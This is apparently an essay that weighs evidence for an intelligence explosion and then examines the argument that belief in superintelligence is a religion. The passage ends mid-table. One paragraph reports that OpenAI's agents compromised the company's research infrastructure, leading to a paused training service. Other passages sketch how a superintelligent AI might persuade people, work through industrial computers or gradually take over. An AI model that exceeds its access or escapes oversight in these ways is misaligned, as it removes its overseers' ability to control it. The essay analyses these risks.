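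Computers can mark answers in mathematics and programming, which helps to explain these results. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt a problem many times and reward the attempts that succeed, and this works best when a computer can do the marking. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, but all three concentrate on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

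A model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis may still guess at ordinary facts, which weakens any claim that it is omniscient. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly, instead of declining to answer. (This doesn't mean that 59 percent of all its answers were wrong.) The fault is not common to all leading models, since Google's Gemini 4 Argon had guessed on only 4 percent the month before.

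### AI research without people

Research on AI includes plenty of programming, but someone also has to decide what to try. OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how much of this work AI can do. It counts how often its agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks on a computer, finish the jobs its researchers give them without any human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) came out on 18 November. Its main estimates were:

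| Task given to the agents | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 46% in October, up from 23% in March |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 35% in October, up from 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% from August to mid-October |
| Writing the code that runs finished models | 25% from August to mid-October |

Coding agents' estimated success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, but better models may not explain all of the increase. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. Researchers who have learned what an agent is good at will give it fewer tasks it is likely to fail.

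OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention.

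OpenAI's researchers disagree about how long people will remain better than AI agents at coming up with research ideas. The Rundown AI reports that researchers interviewed by OpenAI complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They said that people came up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, a recent model, but that OpenAI's coding agent helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last.

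At Anthropic, Claude led 26 percent of AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude "led" a task if it completed most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervised. Anthropic relied partly on Claude's own ratings to produce the 26 percent figure, which can't be compared directly with OpenAI's success rates.

Models did much worse on several tests of judgement than on programming. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In August 2026 Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, which tests whether a model can pick which of two AI safety research proposals experts preferred. The best model picked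 the experts' choice in 60 percent of the 92 pairs, against an estimated 77 percent for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would often score five points above or below 50 percent, so the rerun doesn't show that models are getting worse at this. But it gives no sign that they are improving nearly as fast as they have in mathematics.

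The evidence from ordinary office work is similar. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

The writer Ramez Naam thinks these weaknesses undermine the most dramatic charts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares METR-style estimates with data from real tasks inside OpenAI and Google, looking at how long a task can be if the model must succeed 80 percent of the time. An extrapolation from METR's data gives the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at that standard, 133 times Naam's central estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal tasks. When he matched the models more closely, the ratio was still 33. He blames benchmark design, since a task that a computer can mark is tidier than most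 real work.

Some critics have objected that researchers may give agents impossible tasks. This matters a good deal when the standard of success is so high, because if a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect researcher would succeed only 80 percent of the time. Naam's ratios may therefore exaggerate the gap. But impossible tasks would not explain why agents do so much better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves models to users, unless most of the impossible tasks involved writing serving code.

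### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion requires AI that not only helps with research but also makes the next AI better at helping, by enough to keep the process going.

AI already seems to be speeding up its own development. METR examined Anthropic's progress in October 2026 with unusual access to the company, and estimated that its models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was making AI progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. By their reckoning, this put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario from their group, the AI Futures Project. They now think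 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027.

Outsiders can't check much of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR also had to infer how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI, because the assessment was not a controlled experiment.

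*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a later METR pilot experiment that avoids this last problem, though on a very small scale. Researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a piece of training software run faster. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to do as well as people with the older one did in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. This is good evidence that a newer model can help people more than its predecessor, but it covers only one task, whose result is easy to check by timing the software.

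In July 2026 Sam Altman went further and said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." An invited researcher disagreed in Mapping Ignorance's *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026). A 1.7-fold or 1.9-fold speed-up doesn't settle whether the singularity has begun, because progress can double in pace once and then stay at that pace for decades.

### What an explosion would need

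Whether the process speeds itself up depends on the returns to research. Suppose that each time the cumulative research on AI software doubles, the software's ability doubles r times. Suppose also that AI does all the research, and that doubling its ability doubles the research done each day. Each doubling of ability then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

If r is 2, each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the last, so an unlimited number of doublings would fit into about three and a half times the length of the first. Physical limits would intervene before then, but observers would certainly call the result an explosion. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is one half, each takes twice as long as the one before, and progress slows down even though AI does all the work. Fully automating AI research is therefore not enough for an explosion, because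 good ideas may become harder to find faster than AI becomes better at finding them.

Nobody has measured r well enough to settle the question. METR concluded that it had observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds this alarming and takes it as support for the fast view. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, where AI helps build better AI.) METR's finding is relevant evidence, but a bottleneck that appears only at ten times the present pace would not be visible yet.

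Believers also point to speed and copying. Raising and educating a human researcher takes more than twenty years. A company that has trained one capable AI can run another copy as soon as it has the chips, and every copy starts with everything the first one learned in training. OpenAI already has a modest version of this, with agents that ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, according to The Rundown AI.

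Copies of a model are less useful than they sound if they share a weakness. If the model can't tell a good proposal from a bad one, a thousand copies might spend their time on the same bad proposal, whereas a thousand human researchers have different teachers and hunches, and some of them will notice what the others have missed. Believers can answer that developers could vary the copies' instructions or training, and that the copies need only one good idea among many if they can test them all. The cost of testing would then limit how useful the copies are.

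To find out whether a new method trains a better model, researchers usually have to train one, and thinking faster does not make the chips run faster. If waiting for experiments takes up half of a project's time, even infinitely fast thinking can only double the pace, and if it takes up a tenth, the limit is a tenfold increase. OpenAI made a similar concession in its September report, where it wrote that as automation progresses, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. It also expects that computing power may become a tighter limit.

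The reply is that waiting time can shrink too, because a better researcher chooses more informative experiments, learns more from small ones and writes code that finishes sooner. Participants in METR's pilot spent their eight hours on making code finish sooner. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats today's waiting time as fixed, but some results only appear when a company trains a large model, and better planning can't entirely remove that wait.

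Maciej Cegłowski raised a different objection in a 2016 talk, arguing that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep going up. Stephen Hawking, for all his brilliance, couldn't have talked a cat into a carrier (Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* summarises the talk). Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives a more technical version. On the Celsius scale, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30, but Lewis argues that no scale of AI capability has equal steps like these. Scores and time horizons measure something related to capability, but a steady rise in one of them could correspond to a large or small gain in the abilities people care about. If Lewis is right, the calculation with r above is also suspect, because it treats "ability" as something that can double.

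An explosion in AI research ability would be possible even if general intelligence could not be measured on a single scale. Believers can define research ability by something measurable, such as the computing power a company needs to train a model to a given standard. But a machine that is superb at reducing the computing power needed to train AI would not automatically be superb at diplomacy or cancer research, so believers have to argue separately that skill in one brings skill in the others. This is hard to take for granted because the models of 2026 are uneven, producing proofs of famous theorems but also useless test designs.

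### From intelligence to power

Some of AI's admirers and most of its critics imagine that if AI became much better than people at nearly every mental task, power over the world would quickly follow.

One reason to expect godlike ability from AI is the history of our own species. Human brains are only a few times larger than those of chimpanzees, yet people decide whether chimpanzees survive. An AI that could do a century of research in a year might open a similar gap between itself and humans by developing new medicines, materials and weapons. Sceptics reply that a person alone in a forest is not much more powerful than a chimpanzee, and that humans became powerful by accumulating tools and institutions over thousands of generations. This weakens the comparison, but believers reasonably answer that an AI trained on human writing starts with much of the knowledge those generations accumulated.

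A highly intelligent AI would still need some way to act on the physical world. General-purpose language models are only beginning to control machines directly. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis gave several of them a simulated humanoid robot and ten tasks, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Unlike a real robot, a simulated one cannot injure anyone or wear out. But an AI might not need robots of its own, because it could hire or persuade people, or work through the computers that already run factories and power stations.

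The world is also hard to predict. Small errors in a weather forecast grow until the forecast is useless. If they double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about twenty days, because a thousand is roughly ten doublings. Faster computers help similarly little with some calculations. If the only way to find the right setting for a row of switches is to try every combination, each extra switch doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more switches in the same time.

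These limits would defeat a machine that needed to foresee everything, but they matter less for one that only has to do better than people, who face the same limits. A farmer who irrigates a field gains more control over the harvest without learning to predict the rain. A clever enough mathematician may also find a solution without trying every setting of the switches. The objection is strongest where a plan depends on how many people react over several years, because a superintelligence might have to act, wait for people to respond, and then adjust.

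The laws of physics rule out unlimited power but permit machines vastly more capable than we are, which leaves more room for machine ability than either side usually mentions. Nothing can send a signal faster than light, and every computer needs energy. But signals travel through a computer's wiring at least a million times faster than along a human nerve, and a human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than an old-fashioned light bulb.

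### Whether institutions would slow it down

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* makes the best-developed argument that superhuman ability would not quickly turn into power. They separate inventing an AI method from building useful products with it, and both from the slower process of people adopting those products and reorganising their work around them. Each stage can only go so fast. If a company built an AI that diagnosed illness better than any doctor, hospitals would still have to test it, satisfy regulators, train staff and decide who was liable for mistakes. The limits are tightest where errors could kill people, which is also where an AI would have the most power.

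Some sceptics think the debate pays too much attention to intelligence. People's brains have hardly changed since the Stone Age, yet technology has made people enormously more powerful, and AI is one more technology they can use. These sceptics would therefore compare an AI acting alone with people who have AI tools, laws and control of the electricity supply. A superintelligent machine would look much less godlike beside those people than beside someone with only simple tools.

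Believers reply that the most important institution is the AI company itself, which adopts AI very quickly. OpenAI valued its median researcher's daily use of agents at a little over $600 in mid-August and $2,400 in October. Some of the increase reflects a shift to more expensive models, but this is still much faster than hospitals adopt new technology. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen inside one company while regulators were still reviewing the first application for approval. Competition might then push other institutions to adopt AI faster, since an army or a bank that waited ten years could lose to one that didn't.

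This is a strong reply on research. It is weaker on physical power, because the AI would eventually have to act outside the company, where it would need building permits and clinical trials or a way round them. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with members of the AI Futures Project that a strong form of AGI would not fit their description of AI as a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. The two sides still disagreed about how likely that was. Kapoor's more recent remarks suggest that the results of 2026 have not changed his mind. According to Newsroom America, when METR published its November update, he welcomed its move towards more creative tests and said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

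People may also resist AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios in which humanity gradually loses control to AI, because they show a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He borrows military technology historian Alex Roland's comparison of an invention to an open door that people decide whether to walk through. Fear of superintelligence could provoke strikes, bans or wars well before any superintelligence existed, and these might delay AI, redirect it or make rival governments build it faster.

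The image of the door fits tools better than agents, which can take steps nobody chose. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Jedlička could point out that people noticed and turned the machines off, but a believer could answer that these agents got that far without being superintelligent, and that people might not notice superintelligent ones in time.

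### Observation and inference

AI has beaten experts at many tasks with checkable answers, including some of the hardest problems in mathematics. Agents now finish a large share of the jobs that AI researchers choose for them, but no company has shown that its research can proceed without people choosing the jobs. There is also decent evidence, much of it hidden from the public, that AI has nearly doubled the speed of at least one company's progress.

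A self-sustaining intelligence explosion is still an inference, which depends on returns to research that nobody has measured and on skill in AI research spreading to judgement and to other fields. Godlike power over the physical world is a further inference, because even an AI that had made itself far more intelligent than humans would need materials, energy and either people's cooperation or a way to do without it. The results in mathematics make such an AI easier to take seriously than it was in 2016, when Cegłowski gave his talk, but they are not evidence that it could meet those needs.

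## The argument that belief in superintelligence is a religion

A person who cannot judge the returns to AI research might look instead at the people making the forecasts. They expect a being far greater than themselves to arrive within a lifetime, and think it will either save everyone or destroy them. They have founders and revered texts, and some believe that the few who understand what is coming must prepare for it. Many listeners feel they have heard this before. Their suspicion amounts to an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

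1. Belief in superintelligence has the features of a religion: an apocalypse, salvation, immortality, prophets, and an elect, meaning a small group who know the truth and have a special part to play.
2. Beliefs with those features are usually false, or people hold them for reasons other than evidence.
3. Everyone should therefore discount the belief in superintelligence.

Premise 2 joins two claims that need different support. "Usually false" is a claim about a track record, which someone could check by counting how many past prophecies failed. "For reasons other than evidence" is a debunking explanation, like the neighbour's remark about the violinist's father.

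### Who makes the argument

Maciej Cegłowski gave the best-known version of this argument in a talk in Zagreb in October 2016. People still read the text, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), and Boing Boing summarised it in June 2026. Cegłowski asks his audience to imagine robed visitors who announce that a UFO will arrive in two years and, after an hour's conversation, completely convince the listener. Taking the *inside view* means judging the visitors' arguments on their merits, in which case the listener should start preparing for the UFO. Taking the *outside view* means ignoring the content and looking at the people and their circumstances. The robes, the remote compound and the habit of speaking in unison all suggest a cult.

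Cegłowski argues that it can be reasonable to ignore an argument one cannot answer. He borrows this defence from Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. As a young man, Alexander read cranks' alternative histories and found each one convincing, then found the rebuttals convincing too. Since the histories contradicted one another, he concluded that he was too easily persuaded to trust his own judgement of them.

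Cegłowski thinks superintelligence calls for the same caution. He says believers imagine building something "functionally identical with God", which lets even committed atheists enjoy the comforts of faith. In his account, the machine is all-powerful and all-knowing, and is either benevolent or the Devil. Its believers feel they must act immediately, and they need money. He counts four ways in which the theory offers immortality. Medical technology might keep the body young for ever, or a computer might run a scan of the brain. An AI might reconstruct the dead from records and other people's memories. And if our universe is a simulation, whoever runs it might be persuaded to restore a backup. These resemblances are only part of Cegłowski's case. He first gives eleven objections to the technical argument, then offers the outside view to people who still find that argument persuasive.

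Briggs (2022), in *The AI messiah*, bases his case for doubt almost entirely on the failure of past prophecies. He was writing on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. He imagines a man who says that God is coming to earth, perhaps in 200 years but perhaps in 20. If people have prepared, they will enjoy heaven on earth, and otherwise everyone will die or suffer something worse. He thinks most arguments for large investments in AI safety have the same form. People have made many such claims and all of them have been wrong so far, so he gives these arguments "very close to zero weight". He also points out that many effective altruists pledge part of their income, eat special diets and discuss key texts in small groups, but he uses these habits only to explain why a messiah might appeal to the movement.

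Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, focuses more on motive. *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, an extract from his book *Tech Agnostic*, argues that computing culture keeps recycling religious ideas because people evolved those patterns to cope with anxiety about death and the future. In Nautilus he applies the comparison to technology as a whole, which he describes as the dominant faith of our time. He is also kinder to religion than most people who use the comparison, and grants that its stories can have great beauty. His objection, which would hold even if the engineers succeeded, is that people are trying to escape mortality when they could spend their short lives caring for one another.

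Some of Epstein's evidence is weak. He describes Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI tortures everyone who knew it might exist and failed to help create it, as the basis of a larger and more influential community of belief than Levandowski's church. But Epstein also reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum where it appeared, banned discussion of it, saying that it had psychologically damaged some readers. This shows that a few people took the idea seriously enough to be frightened, but not that a community formed around it. Epstein has a much better example in Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist who says that the resurrection of the dead and the singularity are the same thing in his mind.

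The argument became more political in 2026. Geoff Shullenberger made a version of it in the Washington Post in August, and Maréchal (2026) followed in September with *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*. Maréchal complains that people in mainstream debate treat the believers' conclusions, such as the claim that AI is the most transformative technology of all time, as settled fact but avoid mentioning the stranger beliefs behind them. She describes the machines believers expect as "omniscient and omnipotent", which is more than most forecasters claim. Her complaint is a good reason to examine the conclusions, but strange beliefs can lead to a correct conclusion. Johannes Kepler's reverence for the sun as an image of God, for example, helped persuade him that the planets go round it.

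These writers differ widely on how much to discount the argument for superintelligence. Briggs would all but ignore it, while Cegłowski wants people to hesitate. If Epstein's explanation is right, it mainly shows that the believers' confidence is weaker evidence than it seems.

### What scholars of religion have found

Scholars noticed the resemblance long before ChatGPT. The historian David Noble published *The Religion of Technology* in 1997. According to a summary quoted in The New Atlantis, the book traces the modern devotion to technology to a strain of Christianity that saw invention as a way to reverse the effects of the Fall, when Adam and Eve lost paradise. Noble followed this hope from medieval monks to the engineers of the space programme and the founders of AI. His thesis helps sceptics less than they might expect, because people with religious motives can still build technology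 that works, as some of those who sent rockets to the moon did.

Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology at Knox College, told Fauria that in ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses God promises a new world, and people need a "glorious new body" to live in it. In the early 2000s, Geraci noticed similar language in predictions about AI, and he wrote *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) about it. The parallel is close in the writings of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expect people to leave their bodies behind and live on as software.

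The sociologist Stef Aupers spent four months in Silicon Valley in 2001 and interviewed about 40 people who worked in AI, virtual reality and related fields. He recalls in *The future of the religious past*, an essay for The Immanent Frame, an online forum on religion and secularism, that one programmer told him, "I will become a god!" Others talked about software as if it were alive or haunted, because they could no longer predict what it would do. A designer in Sunnyvale expected people to bargain with AIs as their ancestors had bargained with spirits.

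Aupers' interviews are some of the best evidence for premise 2's claim about motive because they date from 2001, when no machine could hold a sensible conversation. The interviewees' hopes therefore cannot have been a response to what AI had achieved. But such hopes cannot explain everyone's belief. Hinton and Bengio, for example, began their warnings only after seeing what the new language models could do.

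Aupers also cites the anthropologist Beth Singler, who has found that new religious movements are emerging rapidly around AI, and gives examples such as Theta Noir, whose members trust AI to save humanity from all evil. Like Way of the Future, these groups are weak evidence about researchers who merely expect AI to become powerful. Aupers concedes that the evidence is "overly anecdotal", and that reverence for AI as a kind of spirit falls outside the usual academic definition of religion because it has no long tradition, institutions or established doctrines. He would rather widen the definition. That is reasonable for a sociologist, but a critic who adopts the wider definition can't assume that what is known about churches applies to everything it covers.

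Most of this work describes the belief without trying to refute it. In *Beginning the intelligence age* (The Immanent Frame, 2026), Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion at the University of Wisconsin, objects to using the comparison with religion as a refutation. She criticises the philosopher Émile Torres, who attributes belief in a coming age of machine intelligence to atheists whose lives lacked the meaning religion provides. She says that when Torres calls the belief a "secular religion", the charge is that it is religion posing as science. She instead treats the phrase as "not a gotcha but a guidepost" that shows where to look when people assign miracles to a coming age.

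Van Geuns finds a story about inheritance. Sam Altman thanks earlier generations for building the "scaffolding" of progress, and she argues that such language presents all of human culture as preparation for AI. Companies train their models on what everybody's ancestors wrote and drew, then rent the resulting intelligence back to the public by subscription. This is a serious criticism of the companies, but it does not bear on how intelligent the models will become, and it might matter even more if they became very intelligent.

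J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen, who introduce the series, go further. In The Immanent Frame's *Digital intervention*, they call the singularity "an apocalyptic fantasy about a messianic robot God", and argue that such projections distract people from corporate power and from the land, water and energy that AI consumes. They close by saying that most new technologies end up as "neither everything nor nothing". As a forecast about AI, that is a sensible starting point, but nothing in the study of religion shows that AI will turn out like most technologies.

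### Apocalypse and extinction

Hopeful believers have most of the features in premise 1. *What AI debates have to do with alchemy* (Farrell, 2026), a review of Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever*, quotes Yudkowsky's ambitions for humanity, which include "[p]erfect health, immortality". *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) describes a dream in which technology frees the mind from an imperfect, mortal body. Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto is written like a creed, with one sentence after another beginning "We believe".

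Not everyone who works on advanced AI fits this picture. In an essay excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* (2026), Avital Balwit of Anthropic writes that "building God" is a running joke that nobody she has met means literally. Rayan Krishnan has heard people say it in earnest, so the two presumably know different people or interpret the same people differently. Balwit is an agnostic who has started to pray and says that no one has answered so far. If AI filled the place of God for her, she would have less reason to pray. The AI researchers who gave forecasts in the 2023 survey also had no obvious prophet in common.

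The doomers are the hardest case for premise 1, because they expect no salvation by default. Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas who has written a book on how people came to think about human extinction, argues in the Noema essay *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* that extinction is a modern idea and nearly the opposite of apocalypse. In a religious apocalypse, history reaches its goal as God punishes the wicked and rewards the just, whereas after human extinction the universe continues with nobody left to be just or wicked. An article in Salon (2023) makes the same point about traditional Christians, who expect the world to be transformed and would have found humanity's complete disappearance inconceivable, since God's plan could not be completed without people.

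This distinction weakens the idea that belief in superintelligence is wishful thinking, because a prediction that everyone will die, with nobody resurrected and no wrongs put right, offers little comfort. Critics can answer that the doomers' story has a way out. An essay for Religion News Service points to an "if" that the two kinds of prophecy share: some people will be spared if they are faithful, or if programmers align AI with human values. The story also gives a very important role to people who believe their own work might save the world, and that role can be attractive even when the odds are bad. But nearly every warning has an "if" of this kind, including a doctor's warning that a patient will die young if they don't stop smoking, so having one doesn't make a warning religious.

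Moynihan accepts that religion may have influenced fears about AI. He compares them with late medieval arguments about omnipotence, in which theologians such as William of Ockham imagined what a God bound by no rule might do. Theologians distinguished what God could do from what he had committed himself to doing, much as AI researchers distinguish what a superintelligence could do from what a well-aligned one would do. Moynihan also suspects that people who expect a well-aligned AI to provide a final answer to humanity's problems have inherited the Christian hope of a thousand years of happiness on earth. He wants people to watch for such distortions, but still thinks the risks are "very real".

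One of Briggs's readers suggested a distortion of this kind. A story about a single godlike machine that arrives and decides everybody's fate resembles the story of the Messiah, and is easy to tell and remember. A future in which millions of ordinary AI systems gradually take over the economy has no central character. If religious stories have shaped people's expectations, people may be paying too much attention to the lone machine and too little to the gradual takeover. That would be a reason to revise the forecast rather than drop it.

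Believers also use premise 1 against each other. Andreessen has called the doomers an apocalypse cult, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026). He and the doomers both expect AI to become enormously powerful, so he cannot think that the resemblance to religion refutes that belief. He is applying the comparison to the part of their view that he rejects.

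### What "religion" means in the argument

"Religion" can mean a set of beliefs that does certain things for people, such as binding them into a community, giving their lives a purpose and guiding their behaviour. It can also mean belief without evidence, which is usually meant as an insult. The argument works only if a single meaning makes both premises true, and neither of these does.

If "religion" means something that serves a social function, premise 1 is plausible, at least for parts of Silicon Valley and effective altruism, which have communities, moral demands and favourite books. But premise 2 is then doubtful, because plenty of true beliefs have brought people together and given them a purpose. The campaigners who persuaded Victorian cities to build sewers had a cause, heroes and enemies, and they were right that the cities needed sewers. If "religion" instead means belief without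 evidence, premise 2 is nearly true by definition, at least as a claim about motive. But premise 1 then becomes the claim that people believe in superintelligence without evidence, which the believers deny. A critic would have to examine the evidence to establish that claim, and would then no longer need the comparison with religion.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, makes a related point in its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). It observes that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, but medicine can actually do it. Someone who judged by the promise alone would have to reject medicine along with faith healing.

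Critics have made the same charge against other groups. Moynihan notes that opponents of the climate movement call its scientists fanatics and that conservatives call "woke" politics a religion. Like a religion, the climate movement warns of a coming catastrophe, has a young prophet-like figure in Greta Thunberg, and has rules about what to eat, but temperature records show that the planet is warming. Eugenics fits the comparison even better, because its founder, Francis Galton, said in 1904 that it should become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future". Its scientific claims were often badly wrong and its consequences were terrible. Researchers established both by studying heredity and what governments did in the name of eugenics; they didn't need Galton's remark about religion, and it would not have been enough evidence.

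The test would also apply to organised scepticism. If communities, prophets and converts were enough to discredit belief in superintelligence, they would discredit atheism too. New Atheism, a movement of the 2000s that set out to free public life from religion, had best-selling texts and converts. Its four leading writers, including Richard Dawkins, became known as the Four Horsemen, after the riders in the Book of Revelation. Scott and Klassen call the movement "proselytizing". Torres grew up among evangelicals who expected the apocalypse, joined the New Atheists, then took up the hope of an age of machine intelligence, and finally became what van Geuns calls a "self-described 'ardent apostate'". This is a conversion story, but it is not evidence for or against Torres's views on AI.

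Philosophers argued about a more careful form of the charge in the twentieth century. In 1949 Karl Löwith claimed that the modern idea of progress was Christian hope in secular form, and so could not rightly be called an achievement of reason. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that people had acquired the idea by accumulating discoveries and inventions while the promised end of the world failed to arrive. Religion had led them to expect an answer to the question of where history was going, and when they stopped believing the old answer, they expected more of the idea of progress than it could support. On Moynihan's account, this means that progress can be a good idea that people apply too broadly. The same may be true of superintelligence. An engineer might have sound reasons to expect a machine that outperforms people at research, and then add, out of a habit of hope inherited from religion,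 that it will end death and disagreement.

### The track record

Briggs's version avoids the problem of definitions because it only requires counting failed prophecies. The American preacher William Miller persuaded tens of thousands of people that Christ would return by 22 October 1844, and some of them left their crops in the fields. Secular prophecies have failed too. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) cites the prediction that overpopulation would cause mass starvation and the collapse of society, and says that demand for technological apocalypses far exceeds supply.

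The result of the count depends on the *reference class*, the group of past cases used for comparison. Briggs defines his as claims that a godlike creature is coming, perhaps soon, and that people will either enjoy heaven on earth or perish, depending on how they prepare. No such claim has come true. A reader of his post proposed other comparisons. In 1942 a physicist might have warned that atomic weapons were coming, perhaps in 10 years or in 100. In January 2020 a doctor might have warned that a new disease would kill millions. In 1519 an Aztec scout might have reported that strangers had landed on the coast, and a sensible official might have ignored him because the priests' prophecies had failed so often. Briggs answered that his class did not include every sudden and dramatic change, and that it seemed to him the natural place to start.

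Briggs is entitled to start there, but defining the class by the arrival of a god assumes that the god is the important feature of the claim. If the class is instead predictions by many experts about what their own technology will soon do, the record is mixed. It includes atomic bombs and moon landings, but also several decades of promises about fusion power. The AI field's own record is poor. Vernor Vinge admitted in 1993 that enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. That history is a better reason for doubt than Miller's, because it concerns the same kind of prediction about the same technology. But the early failures are weaker evidence now that machines can do much of what the enthusiasts promised.

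Another difficulty is that nobody would be left to record human extinction, so anyone who looks back over predictions of it will find that all of them failed, whether the danger was tiny or people were lucky. Counting failed predictions is a fairer test for lesser disasters, such as famines and wars, because people survive and remember them. Palladium says that each prediction of doom has its own reasoning, which people should assess separately from the general pattern. Its own list shows why, since it puts global warming beside overpopulation, although the warming is happening and much of what scientists have predicted about it is still in the future.

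Cegłowski opens his talk with an example that supports this advice. Before the first atomic test in 1945, someone at Los Alamos asked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. The fear sounded biblical, but the physicists calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself and found that it could not. They were right because the laws involved were well understood. Cegłowski complains that nobody can do an equivalent calculation for superintelligence, and this is still largely true because nobody has measured the returns to AI research well enough. But that is an objection to the evidence, and it would be just as strong if believers in superintelligence were not religious at all.

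MIRI accepts that if an idea sounds like a crank's, that is some evidence against it, but says this should count for less once someone has heard the arguments. Similarly, price is a reasonable guide to a wine's quality, but much less useful after tasting it. MIRI gives the example of the Wright brothers. Many people before them had wrongly thought they could fly, and anyone who bet against the Wrights for that reason, without looking at the physics, lost money.

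The wine comparison is not entirely fair to Cegłowski, because tasting only helps people who can tell good wine from bad, and he was talking about people who know that they can't. A listener who cannot follow the technical case has little to go on except how the believers look and behave, and should probably still give this outside view some weight. An engineer who can follow the case has less excuse for relying on it. One reader on a rationalist forum asked whether Cegłowski would have given the same talk if Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book he was attacking, had been in the audience with an hour to prepare a response. The question is a good one because several of Cegłowski's eleven objections are jokes, and a listener who already dislikes the believers may laugh without noticing that an answer exists.

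The outside view also has to include the people who work on the technology. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training advanced models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a warning that the industry was "gambling with our lives". Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, backed him in a personal capacity and put the chance of human extinction this decade above 10 percent. Giving up a well-paid job is good evidence of sincerity, but Miller's followers in 1844 were sincere too. Unlike them, Coxon had worked for years with the technology he was making predictions about. That experience makes him a better witness to what the models can do now than to what they will do by 2030. Gilman also passes on the complaint that Hubinger's figure has no visible calculation behind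 it.

### How much religious talk should lower belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in response to evidence, shows what the religion argument needs. In terms of odds, it is

odds after = odds before × P(talk if true) / P(talk if false)

"Talk" here means people discussing the technology in religious terms. P(talk if true) is the chance of hearing such talk if superintelligence is coming within decades, and P(talk if false) is the chance of hearing it if superintelligence is not.

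Suppose a person begins at even odds, a 50 percent belief, and thinks religious talk is 90 percent likely if the claim is false, since people have so often talked that way about things that never came. The result then depends on how likely the talk would be if the claim were true. All the numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured these chances:

| Chance of religious talk if the claim is true | Belief after hearing the talk |
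|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
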